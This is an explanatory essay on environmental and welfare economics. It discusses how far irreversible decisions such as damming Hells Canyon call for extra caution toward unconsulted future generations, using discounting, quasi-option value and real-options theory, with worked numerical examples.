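# How much caution irreversible choices warrant when future people cannot be consulted

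## What does it mean for a choice to be irreversible and for the future to be beyond consultation?

An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo, or that is so difficult or expensive to undo that people lose options for as long as it matters. Flooding a canyon and letting a species die out are examples. Most of the people who will live with the result do not exist yet, so nobody can ask them what they want. Economists and philosophers disagree about the test such a choice should pass. On the ordinary view, the gains need only outweigh the losses, provided the analyst has counted both properly. Others want a margin, so that the gains must be, say, one and a half times or several times as large as the losses.

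Much of the economic debate grew out of a dispute over Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. In 1957 four private utilities jointly proposed a hydroelectric dam there, and two public bodies later proposed rival schemes. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) recounts that, after the parties had argued for ten years about who should build, the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the Federal Power Commission in 1967 and told it to consider whether anyone should. The economist John Krutilla, who gave expert evidence to the commission in 1969, had already pointed out that such choices are asymmetric, because people can still dam a canyon they have left wild but cannot restore the wild canyon once they have dammed it.

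Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, put that asymmetry into a mathematical model. In it, the developed part of an area can grow or stay the same size but never shrink. Without that restriction, they wrote, much of the conflict between developers and preservers would vanish. If the dam turned out to be a mistake, people would pull it down, and the loss would be limited to the years it had stood.

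### How irreversible is irreversible?

Fisher and colleagues recognised that "never" is too strong, and they considered two ways development could be reversed. People can pay to restore a place, as they have done with some old coal workings, though money will not bring back an extinct species or an old-growth redwood forest. Or they can wait for the land to go wild again naturally. If it does so at a constant yearly rate δ, an area D of developed land shrinks to D × e^(−δt) after t years. At 2% a year, half of the development has gone after about 35 years. At 0.2%, it takes nearly 350. Both changes count as reversible because both rates are above zero, but only the faster reversal would be of much use to anybody who regretted the decision.

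The decision to build a dam can sometimes be reversed. High Country News (1995) reported that a federal study of the Elwha River in Washington State had concluded that removing its two dams was the best way to restore the salmon runs. The economist John Loomis estimated that the American public would be willing to pay $3.5 billion a year for a restored river. Later generations have since removed both dams, at a price, after most of a century without the salmon.

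A workable definition of irreversibility has to allow for degrees. In 1974 the French economist Claude Henry defined a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the range of choices open later. Both "greatly" and "long" are adjustable. Irreversibility is also defined here by lost options rather than physical states, which seems right. If engineers could restore a valley, but only at a cost no government would ever pay, the valley is gone for practical purposes. It also matters who has to do the restoring, since a poor village may never be able to afford a repair that a rich country could finance in ten years.

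In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues that people who worry about irreversibility mean a large and lasting change for the worse. He is replying to the objection that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. But permanence by itself is no reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet it doesn't call for a protective policy. Henry's definition leads to much the same conclusion, because an afternoon of tennis leaves tomorrow's choices almost exactly as they were.

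### Lost flexibility and lost things

Once the trivial cases are out of the way, Sunstein finds two different worries left under the one word.

One sense of irreversibility comes from environmental economics and concerns flexibility. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining currently costs too much, because owning the land gives her the option to mine if costs fall. A government that leaves Hells Canyon undammed also keeps an option open, but it goes without the electricity a dam would generate. Such options are useful only because planners don't know what future costs will be or what people will want.

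The other worry, which comes from environmental ethics, is that nothing can substitute for a lost species or wild river. An artificial watercourse might carry the same water along the same route and still fail to replace the river, because part of what people valued was its origin and history. Sunstein calls this incommensurability, meaning that people do not value a species, or a friendship, on the same scale as money. He adds that this does not make such things infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions for their children and skip others, and people will pay only a limited amount to protect a beach.

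An irreversible choice can raise two worries, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something distinctive. They often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur alone. A company that builds a factory it could never resell loses flexibility without destroying anything unique. An all-knowing planner who floods Hells Canyon loses no useful flexibility, because the planner has nothing left to learn, but still submerges the deepest gorge on the continent. Sunstein thinks flexibility fits climate change best, while distinctiveness fits extinction.

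The worries about flexibility and distinctiveness also lead to different kinds of advice. Flexibility supports paying a premium, an extra amount to keep the choice open. In principle somebody could calculate it, although Sunstein says only that its size "depends on the details". Distinctiveness doesn't support any particular amount. It is a reason for the people deciding to keep in mind what sort of thing they are about to lose, which Sunstein concedes is hard to put into operation. The worry about flexibility is therefore more helpful for setting a numerical threshold, though that doesn't make it more important.

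### What is missing when nobody can ask

A generation could have reasons to avoid permanent losses even if future people had no claim on it. It could want to keep its own options open. It could also want certain things to outlast it, as Spiekermann (2022) observes in *Irreversible loss*. He adds that the living may owe it to later generations to avoid some permanent losses, but warns that theories of such duties are hard to spell out. Part of the difficulty is that "we cannot consult them" covers several separate problems.

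Engineers can ask people living in a town just below the proposed dam what the river is worth to them. The townspeople can consent to the project or refuse it, and they can bargain for better terms by hiring lawyers, voting or holding out. They can also accept or refuse compensation. People born in 2150 can do none of this.

It helps to keep these apart because solving one may not solve the others. Forecasts can supply some of the missing information. For example, trends in how people use wild places are some evidence of how their descendants will use them. But even if a forecaster were certain that the people of 2150 would approve of the dam, the planners would still not have those people's agreement. Ethicists disagree about whether the lack of agreement matters when the answer is certain, and more data cannot settle that dispute.

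Living people can give future people some bargaining power by standing in for them. After the 1967 ruling, in Banzhaf's words, preservationists "had a seat at the table". They had their own reasons for wanting a wild river. Their interests overlapped with those of later visitors, perhaps to a large extent on Hells Canyon, but that overlap isn't guaranteed on the next question. When a generation wants both cheap power and low taxes now, there is no opposing lobby whose members will bear the consequences in a hundred years.

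The present generation can always put money into a fund for later ones, which makes compensation look easier, but later generations cannot turn the fund down. They might reasonably say that the sum is too small, or that they would have preferred the canyon to any sum. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) allows for losses where a remedy exists but is inadequate, and adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is adequate. Living victims can at least be asked, but when the victims are future people, everyone who sets the amount is an outsider.

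### Three ways in which later people may differ

If we could poll people living in 2150, their answers might differ from today's because they know more, have different tastes, or hold different values. These reasons have very different implications for anyone deciding today.

Later people may want the same things as the present generation but have better facts, such as how cheap other sources of electricity became or whether the fish survived. Fisher and colleagues expected the gains from a Hells Canyon dam to shrink over time as new power plants made the alternative cheaper. Where knowledge is the only difference, the present generation has every reason to defer to later people. Sunstein adds that future generations will almost certainly be richer, and so better able to deal with whatever they inherit. This is a reason to leave some problems to them, although waiting can also remove the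 means of solving those problems.

Later people may enjoy wilderness more than their ancestors did, or much less. Fisher and colleagues thought the demand for wilderness trips was growing fast, partly because incomes were rising and better-educated people seemed to prefer spending their leisure outdoors. Such a change in tastes alters what the canyon is worth but not the standard for judging it, which is still that people should be able to have what they enjoy. Preference uncertainty means not knowing how these tastes will change, where they do not depend on the choice itself.

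Disagreements about values go deeper, because they are about what should count at all. In 1906, for example, San Francisco asked the federal government for permission to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite, and got it after a seven-year fight. John Muir, founder of the Sierra Club, called the valley a temple. Gifford Pinchot, the leading forester of the day, admitted that keeping it wild was an appealing idea in itself, but he held that public land should go to whatever use served the most people. On Banzhaf's account, he treated love of wild places as a private feeling with no role in public decisions. A survey showing that many people shared Muir's feeling might not have moved him, because he already acknowledged the feeling and thought it shouldn't count.

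In a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, which included a study of the Snake River, Krutilla left the appeal of wilderness out of the calculation of economic efficiency. By 1969 he was including it. He loved the outdoors and may have cared about wild rivers all along, but he had changed his rule for what an economist should count. A dam approved under the 1958 rule would have remained long after Krutilla himself had abandoned that rule.

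If later people's values have changed, deferring to them is no longer the obvious course. They might have thought harder than anyone alive today, or their values might have drifted. The dam could be part of the reason, since children who grow up waterskiing on a reservoir may see nothing missing. Values shaped by the choice itself are called endogenous values, and they make later approval weaker evidence that the choice was right.

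### A margin, and what might justify it

Comparing gains and losses across futures that nobody can foresee requires a common measure, usually expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam would bring $90 million in benefits after building costs, and later people are equally likely to value the lost canyon at $20 million or $100 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = $60 million, so the dam has an expected net gain of $30 million. If later people value the canyon at $100 million, the dam is a mistake that loses $10 million. Someone who goes by expected value accepts that possibility because the equally likely gain of $70 million outweighs it.

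The required ratio is the number k in the rule "go ahead only if the gains are at least k times the losses". In the example, the gains are 1.5 times the expected losses. The dam is therefore built if k is 1, which is ordinary weighing, but the canyon is left as it is if k is 2, because the benefits would have to reach $120 million. The general case for extra caution is that k should be above 1 when a choice is irreversible and the people who will bear its losses cannot be asked.

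A value of k means little unless we know what the analyst counted as gains and what as losses. Suppose the $90 million gain is $120 million of electricity minus $30 million of building costs. If the analyst counts those costs as losses instead, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33 (120 divided by 90), though nothing about the dam has changed. This doesn't affect the decision if k is 1, but it reverses the decision if k is 1.4.

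The value of keeping a choice open has a similar effect. If the analyst adds $40 million to the losses for the lost option, the dam fails at a k of 1, as it would have on the original figures at any k above 1.5. Some arguments about margins are therefore really about losses left off the list, and an analyst who adds a missing loss and then also applies a margin to account for it has counted it twice.

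Defenders of a margin give three reasons for it. The first is that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. Planners who could find out whether the canyon is worth $20 million or $100 million would like to know before they flood it, and economists call the extra value of waiting to learn quasi-option value. This reason weakens as learning anything useful becomes less likely.

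Imposing risk on people without their consent is a separate reason for caution, and it would apply even if everyone knew the exact odds and expected to learn nothing more. People often take gambles at even odds on their own behalf. At Hells Canyon, however, one group would take the gamble and get the electricity, while another group that never agreed to it might bear the $100 million loss.

The remaining reason to demand a wider margin is that some losses cannot be compensated for. This reason concerns the bad outcome itself, whatever its probability. If the canyon has no substitute, then $100 million is what people would have given up to keep it, and paying them that amount afterwards may not make up for the loss. Sunstein has the same worry about distinctive things. He proposes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, but he gives no ratio for it and says that no algorithm exists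 for applying it.

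## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis say about a permanent loss?

Requiring a ratio above 1 adds to cost-benefit analysis, so it matters how much caution the ordinary method already contains. According to the basic rule taught in introductory courses, a policy should go ahead if the present value of its benefits exceeds the present value of its costs (Pindyck 2006, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*). This is a required ratio of exactly 1. Nearly all the argument is about how to calculate the present values.

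### The price of an endless loss

A gain or loss of B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss of 100 next year counts as about 97 today. Because the discount compounds, a loss of 100 in 200 years counts as about 0.27.

Losing a canyon for good means losing what it provides every year. If that is worth 1 a year and the discount rate is 3%, the present value of the loss is 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ and so on forever, which adds up to 1/0.03, or about 33. An endless loss therefore has a finite and fairly low present value, and a dam with a present value of 34 would pass. About 95% of the 33 comes from the first hundred years, and the losses to everyone who lives after that account for less than 2.

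Small changes in the discount rate, r, make a large difference over a century. Pindyck calculates that $100 of benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2% and only $2 at 4%. The US government put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $7 or less during Donald Trump's first term and at $190 under Joe Biden, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes much of that variation to discount rates. Someone who wanted a required ratio of 2 or 3 could get a bigger effect by arguing for a lower discount rate instead, without appealing to caution.

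### Where the discount rate comes from

Many economists start from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + μg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. At μ = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The product μg is the discount for later people's greater wealth. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is a discount on effects simply because they come later, and it would apply even if our descendants were no richer than we are.

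In Britain, the Treasury's manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, has used ρ = 0.5%, μ = 1 and g = 2%, plus 1% for catastrophic risk, for a discount rate of 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 3%. They cut g to 1.5%, in line with official growth forecasts, and raise μ to 1.25. They also subtract half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, because the fear of a crash makes saving more valuable. That gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%, which they adjust to 2% after checking it against bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then add 1% for risk, because the typical public project pays off best when the economy is doing well. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the Treasury will cut its rate to 3% and give full details in the budget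 on 28 October.

ρ is the only part of the discount rate that gives future people less weight simply because they live later, and it makes up half a percentage point of the 3%. Some welfare theorists would set it at zero. That would raise the present value of an endless loss of 1 a year from 33 to 40, a useful increase but not enough to change the decision about many canyons. The rest of the rate depends on forecasts and on judgements about risk and inequality that also apply between living people.

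### Why an irreplaceable asset gains value

These calculations assume that the canyon is worth the same every year, which Krutilla thought was a serious mistake. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) included both the falling value of a dam as other power gets cheaper and the growing demand for wild places. These values move in opposite directions because engineers can find other ways to generate power but cannot create another Hells Canyon.

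If the loss is b in the first year and grows at a yearly rate a, each term in the endless sum is (1 + a)/(1 + r) times the one before, and the total is b/(r − a). With b = 1, r = 3% and a = 2%, the total is 1/0.01 = 100, three times the figure without growth. If a ever matched r and stayed there, the sum would grow without limit and no finite gain could justify the loss. Meanwhile, the dam's yearly benefit shrinks. If it also starts at 1 and falls by 1% a year, its total is 1/(0.03 + 0.01) = 25.

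A canyon and a dam that look equally good in the first year can thus differ in value by a factor of four over their lifetimes. The canyon's defenders are using a required ratio of 1 and counting all the years, but to someone who looks only at first-year figures, they would seem to be using a required ratio of 4.

### The Hells Canyon test

For the Hells Canyon hearings, Krutilla and his colleagues could not put a price on everything the canyon provides, so they calculated the smallest first-year value that would make keeping the canyon as good as damming it. They then checked whether the canyon's first-year value was at least that high.

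Conventional accounting gave the dam a benefit equivalent to $2.9 million a year. The cost of generating power in thermal plants had been falling by about 4.5% a year for two decades, and the team's central case assumed that technology would improve by a further 4% a year. Allowing for this improvement reduced the dam's gross benefit by only 5 to 10%. But thermal power was already nearly as cheap as the dam's, so the net benefit fell by about half, to a present value of $13.8 million at a 9% discount rate.

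The central case for the canyon assumed that the number of visits would grow by 10% a year at first, and the amount people would pay for each visit by 5%. The total value of visits would then grow by about 15% a year, well above the discount rate, so the simple formula would not have produced a finite answer. The team therefore assumed that the canyon would be full after 20 years, and that growth in demand for visits would slow to the rate of population growth by year 50. Each dollar of first-year value then gave a total present value of $172. Dividing $13.8 million by this gives the threshold, $80,122.

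State wildlife agencies and the US Forest Service had studied how many people used the canyon, and the team priced a projected year's visits at, for example, $5 for a day's fishing and $25 for a day's big-game hunting. The total value was $895,000, which is eleven times the threshold but less than a third of the dam's $2.9 million. Fisher and colleagues concluded that even the most profitable dam was not worth building. They also showed that when a dam's benefits are falling relative to those of wilderness, it should be built either immediately or never.

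The verdict depends on the growth assumptions. In the published tables, the threshold ranges from about $40,000 to $147,000, well below $895,000, but every case assumes that people's willingness to pay for a visit grows by at least 4% a year. With no growth, $895,000 a year forever, discounted at 9%, is worth only $9.9 million, and the analysis favors the dam. Steady growth of roughly 2.5% a year would be enough to reverse that result. Because this is a much weaker assumption than the published one, the paper's conclusion is easier to believe than its exact threshold.

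The prices per visit were educated guesses, because nobody had done systematic demand studies for the canyon. They would have to be eleven times too high to change the answer in the central case. The $895,000 also covers only anglers and hunters, so it omits people who never go. Krutilla had argued earlier, in a passage that Banzhaf (2017) quotes, that the survival of a scenic wonder is part of the real income of people such as Sierra Club members.

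Fisher and colleagues compared expected values with a neutral attitude to risk and applied no margin for caution. Preserving the canyon was the better choice at a required ratio of 1.

Freeman and Groom recommend a similar correction for British projects today. By default, they would have the value of ecosystem services rise at the same rate as income. If income grows by 1.5% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 67. They adjust the yearly benefits rather than the discount rate, so that the same rate can be used for hospitals, roads and wetlands.

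### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be in a century or two. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) shows that this uncertainty moves the effective rate toward the lowest possible one as the horizon lengthens. For example, if a loss of 100 occurs in 200 years, and the correct rate is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, the present value of the loss is about 1.91 at the lower rate and 0.04 at the higher. The average of these is about 0.97, which is equivalent to discounting at about 2.3%. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 0.27.

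| Years until the loss | Present value at 2% | Present value at 4% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.2 | 14.1 | 25.6 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 2.3% |

An analyst who uses expected value should average the two present values. After 200 years, nearly all of that average comes from the 2% case. The single discount rate that would give the same average starts close to 3% and falls towards 2% as the horizon lengthens. A flat 3% rate would have valued the loss in the bottom row at 0.27, less than a third as much.

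An analyst can also compound today's costs forward instead of discounting later benefits back, and then the high rate dominates the result. In the same example, a dollar invested for a century grows to an average of $29, as if the rate were 3.4%. The same uncertainty therefore seems to raise or lower the rate depending on the direction of the calculation. Freeman (2010) concluded that Weitzman was right. He proved that the forward calculation can lead a planner to reject projects that would raise people's expected wellbeing, because it ignores their wish to smooth consumption over time.

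Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003. The schedule HM Treasury describes falls from 3.5% to 3.0% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, and since 2018 the calculation has stopped at 125 years. Freeman and Groom would start at 3% and go down to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75. They found that British consumption since 1830 has been too steady to justify much of a decline, but they think the possibility of persistently lower growth does justify one.

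If 2.25% continued for ever, their schedule would raise the present value of an endless loss of 1 a year from 33 to only about 37. It would triple the present value of a single loss 200 years away, from 0.27% of the loss to 0.84%. Declining rates therefore add little weight to the loss of a canyon that people would miss from tomorrow, but a good deal to damage that starts late, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would stop using standard rates and have analysts assess the effects on welfare directly, because by then tiny errors in the rate compound into enormous ones.

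### Giving the far future a vote

Even at a low discount rate, what happens in the far future has almost no effect on a discounted sum. If there is a limit to how well off any generation can be, then for any amount, however small, there is a date after which nothing can change the total by that much. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, calls this a dictatorship of the present. Ranking outcomes by their long-run average has the opposite fault, which she calls a dictatorship of the future. Any finite number of generations, including everyone alive now, could be miserable without affecting the ranking.

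Her criterion is meant to rule out both. She proves that, under some technical conditions, it must add two parts together:

W = (discounted sum of every generation's wellbeing) + θ × (wellbeing in the very long run)

Suppose θ is 10 and the loss is 1 unit of wellbeing a year for ever. The first part falls by 33 and the second by 10, so a dam whose own benefits fade away must now bring gains of more than 43 to justify the loss. If the loss instead lasted ten thousand years and then ended, the first part would still fall by 33, but the second would not fall at all. It is hard to see why the people living through those ten thousand years should care that the loss will end after they are dead.

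The larger problem for anyone who wants a number is choosing θ, because Chichilnisky's two conditions require that the long run has some weight but don't settle how much. A θ of 10 would rule out some dams, but a θ of 0.001 also meets the conditions and would rule out practically none.

### Could the future simply be paid?

The usual defence of discounting starts from the expectation that economic growth will make future people richer. Harford (2019), in *How this climate change economist changed my world*, expects his great-grandchildren to be vastly richer than him, just as he is vastly richer than his great-grandparents. He finds it hard to reconcile placing a very heavy weight on the far future with how people otherwise behave, since nobody sets aside nine-tenths of their income for later generations. Applied consistently, a very low discount rate would require sacrifices on roughly that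 scale from people poorer than those they would be helping.

This argument holds only if the growth happens. Freeman and Groom accept this for projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparation. They would start the discount rate for these projects at 1.5%, because the benefits arrive when people are worst off.

The other half of the defence is opportunity cost. Money a government spends on preventing a loss could have earned a return elsewhere, and until 2003 the Treasury based its discount rate on private-sector returns. At 3%, £1,000 grows to about £19,000 in a century. If spending £1,000 now on protecting a valley would bring people £5,000 of benefit in a hundred years, investing the money instead would leave them better off.

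A fund of 33 that earns 3% pays out about 1 a year forever, which matches the annual loss. If a dam brings gains of more than 33, its builders could put 33 into such a fund, compensate everyone who will ever miss the canyon, and still have some of the gains left.

Electricity customers could set aside some of their gains for future people, but the rule approves the dam whether or not they do. If they spend the gains on themselves, people in 2150 inherit neither the canyon nor the money. Even if somebody sets up a fund, every government until then has to preserve it, while the canyon stays flooded without any effort. If one generation starts drawing 2 a year from the fund instead of 1, the money runs out in about 23 years.

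If the canyon's value grows by 2% a year, the payments have to grow too, and the fund needs 100 at the start. But a larger fund doesn't solve the problem if nothing people can buy would make up for losing the canyon. Freeman and Groom treat such cases as exceptions to their rule about rising prices. They suggest that the government could price biodiversity separately, starting from its conservation targets and the cost of meeting them.

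British officials have long recognised that a payment future people might never receive raises a question of fairness. HM Treasury's *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* is extra guidance for effects that last more than 50 years and involve very substantial, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. Under the existing rules, analysts rerun very long-term calculations with ρ set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and publish the undiscounted gains and losses over time, so that people can debate fairness separately. That seems more honest, because a second present value still doesn't show which generation bears the losses.

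### Is the required ratio still 1?

Discounting determines how large the gains and losses are, but the rule for comparing them is the same at any rate. Growth in the canyon's value, a declining discount rate and Chichilnisky's long-run term all change the estimated loss. If an analyst prices a loss at 33 when it should be 100, she would have to require gains of about three times her estimate to make the right decision. Once she corrects the price, the gains only need to equal the loss.

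An argument for a ratio above 1 must therefore rest on something that a correct discounted sum leaves out. One candidate is losses that no fund can compensate for. The chance to learn before deciding seems at first to be another, and Freeman and Groom themselves say that extinction and lock-in call for methods that value keeping options open, rather than standard discounting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes one such method, in which immediate development must be better than both waiting and permanent preservation.

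## How much is it worth to wait for more information?

Krutilla's team compared the value of damming Hells Canyon with the value of leaving it wild, using a given forecast of each. Planners who expect their forecasts to improve can also leave the canyon wild for now and decide when they know more. Because a dam is irreversible, new information about the canyon is useful only if they get it before they build.

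In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of new information can count against development. Claude Henry published much the same result that year and named it the irreversibility effect.

### The result in two periods

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives the result in Michael Hanemann's earlier notation. Planners control a tract of wild land for two periods. In the first, they either develop it all (d₁ = 1) or leave it alone (d₁ = 0). They know the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, B₂(d, θ), depends on whether the land is developed by then (d is 1 or 0) and on something they don't yet know, θ, such as whether a plant that grows there has a medical use. E stands for expected value.

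A planner who expects to learn nothing about θ values leaving the land alone for the first period at

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

A planner who expects to know θ before choosing again values it at

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The only difference is the order of "max" and "E". The first planner picks whichever use of the land is better on average. The second learns θ first, then picks the better use for that value. She cannot do worse on average, because she can ignore the news and do what the first planner would have done. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Developing at once is worth the same to both planners, B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], because neither can act on the news afterwards.

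The quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations, V̂(0) − V*(0), and it is never negative. Planners who overlook it will sometimes develop land they should have left undeveloped for another period.

The argument holds even if the benefits are sums of money and the planner is neutral about risk, so that she is indifferent between a certain $50 million and an even chance of $100 million or nothing. She gains by waiting because she can match her choice to the facts.

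### An example

Suppose a dam would provide $50 million in benefits in each of two periods. If left wild, the canyon would be worth $30 million in the first period and either $100 million or nothing in the second, with equal probability. The example omits discounting for simplicity.

Building now brings 50 + 50 = 100. Preserving the canyon permanently brings 30 + 50 = 80 on average, so a planner with only these two options would build the dam. But if she will learn the canyon's value before the second period, she can preserve it first, then keep it if it is valuable and build if it is worthless. That brings 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 105 on average, so she should wait.

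If she preserved the canyon in the first period and learned nothing, she could expect only 80 whatever she did next, because the dam is worth 50 in the second period and the canyon is worth 50 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 105 − 80 = 25.

According to the OECD, the correction applies only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. If the planner in this example could remove the dam at no cost, she would build at once, collect 50, and still pick the better use in the second period, for an average total of 50 + 75 = 125. She would have no reason to wait, because she would learn just as much after building.

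To find the required ratio, let the dam's benefit be b in each period. With no prospect of learning, the planner builds if 2b is more than 80, so b has to be above 40. If she will learn the answer, waiting is worth 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × b, or 80 + 0.5b, so building now is better only if b is above 53.3. The dam must then bring 106.7 in total to justify losing a canyon worth 80, a required ratio of about 1.33. The original dam's ratio is 100 to 80, or 1.25, which is too low.

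The planner is still weighing gains against losses, with one more item among the losses. When b is 53.3, waiting is worth 26.7 more than preserving the canyon for good. Adding this to the losses of 80 gives 106.7, which equals the gains. Arrow and Fisher took the same view of their result. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) quotes a passage in which they say that irreversibility lowers a project's net benefit, and that the planner should weigh what remains in the usual way. They deny that irreversibility is a reason to forbid anything.

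Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper describes quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, which corrects the calculations of a planner who ignores the possibility of learning more later. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, and they agreed with him on the practical point that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately, as one might estimate what anglers would pay for a day's fishing, because it is a result of comparing the strategies properly.

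### How much must the planner expect to learn?

It is optimistic to assume that the second period will bring a complete answer. Suppose instead that biologists will report whether the canyon is valuable or worthless, and that they will be right 80% of the time in either case. The canyon's expected worth is then 0.8 × 100 = 80 after a favorable report and 20 after an unfavorable one. The table gives the required ratio for reports of different accuracy.

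| Reliability of the biologists' report | Expected worth of the canyon after the report | Benefit per period the dam needs | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| Right 60% of the time | 60 or 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80 or 20 | 46.7 | 1.17 |
| Always right | 100 or 0 | 53.3 | 1.33 |

The report that is right 60% of the time does not change the ratio. Even after bad news, a dam that brings 40 in each period is no better than the canyon, so the report gives the planner no reason to change her mind. Quasi-option value therefore depends on how likely the news is to change the decision, and great uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. If planners have almost no idea what people in 2150 will think of a wild river, and expect to know no more in twenty years, then waiting twenty years to learn is worth nothing.

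A small chance of a very large value has the opposite effect. If the canyon has a 10% chance of being worth 500 and is otherwise worthless, its average worth is still 50. But if complete information is coming, the dam must yield 72.7 in each period to justify building it now, a ratio of about 1.8.

The length of the wait matters too. In the two-period example, a planner who waits gives up half of everything the dam could produce. Suppose instead that the dam and the canyon both last ten periods, that the canyon is worth either 100 or nothing in each of the last nine, and that the planner learns which after the first. Accounting for the option to wait then raises the benefit the dam needs from 48 to 87.3 per period, which again makes the ratio about 1.8. Quasi-option value matters most when the delay is short and the project is very long-lived.

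Fisher and Hanemann (1989) applied the method to a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Ordinary corn has to be sown every year, but the wild plant is a perennial, so a successful hybrid might save farmers a great deal of money. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, and they simply chose development benefits of a similar maximum size. On average, later development was worth $3.111 billion and later preservation only $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so in the first period development had to be worth at least that much more than preservation. With so many invented inputs, the figure is only a demonstration, but it shows that the correction can be large even when the odds favor development.

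Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that sewage is slowly filling with nutrients. Past some point the trout may never return, even after the pollution stops, because another species has taken their place. An authority that treats the sewage now can stop later if it learns that the trout were never in danger, or that a later generation doesn't care about them. If it leaves the sewage untreated and the trout disappear for good, it can't bring them back after learning that they were in danger or that a later generation does care. The same reasoning that supports leaving a canyon alone supports acting early in this case.

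### The investor's version

Companies also make commitments they cannot reverse, and financial economists have worked out what waiting is worth to them. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 to build and will make one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 today, and from next year they will sell for either $100 or $300 forever, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth 200 + 200/0.1 = $2,200 today, which leaves a profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, its expected profit is worth 0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600)/1.1, or about $773 today. Waiting is therefore better, even though the benefits of building now are almost 1.4 times the cost. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than about $1,283, which would make the benefits more than about 1.7 times the cost.

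In practice, news arrives bit by bit. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let a project's benefits and its cost both vary randomly from moment to moment and worked out the best time to invest. In their simulations it could be right, on quite ordinary assumptions, to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a version with a fixed cost famous in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*:

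V*/I = β/(β − 1)

I is the cost of the investment, V is what the completed project would be worth today, and V* is the level that V must reach before the investor should stop waiting. V*/I is therefore the required ratio. To find β, one takes the solution greater than 1 of the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the investor misses by not having the project, as a percentage of the project's value.

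β also has a direct meaning. While the investor is waiting, a 1% rise in V makes her option to invest worth β% more. When V reaches V*, investing and waiting are equally good, so the option must be worth V* − I. A further small rise must also add the same amount to both, because otherwise she could do better with a slightly different threshold. A 1% rise adds 1% of V* to the project and β% of (V* − I) to the option. Setting these equal gives V* = β(V* − I), which rearranges into the rule.

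If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%, the middle term of the equation disappears, leaving β(β − 1) = 0.08/σ². At a volatility of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β is 2 and the required ratio is 2.

| Yearly volatility | β | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |

The ratio also depends on the cost of waiting. At 20% volatility, doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.4, and halving the payout rate to 2% raises the ratio to 3.4. Only part of that 3.4 comes from learning. With a 2% payout rate, the ratio would be 2 even if V were perfectly predictable, because V would then grow by 2% a year and the investor would gain by delaying the investment.

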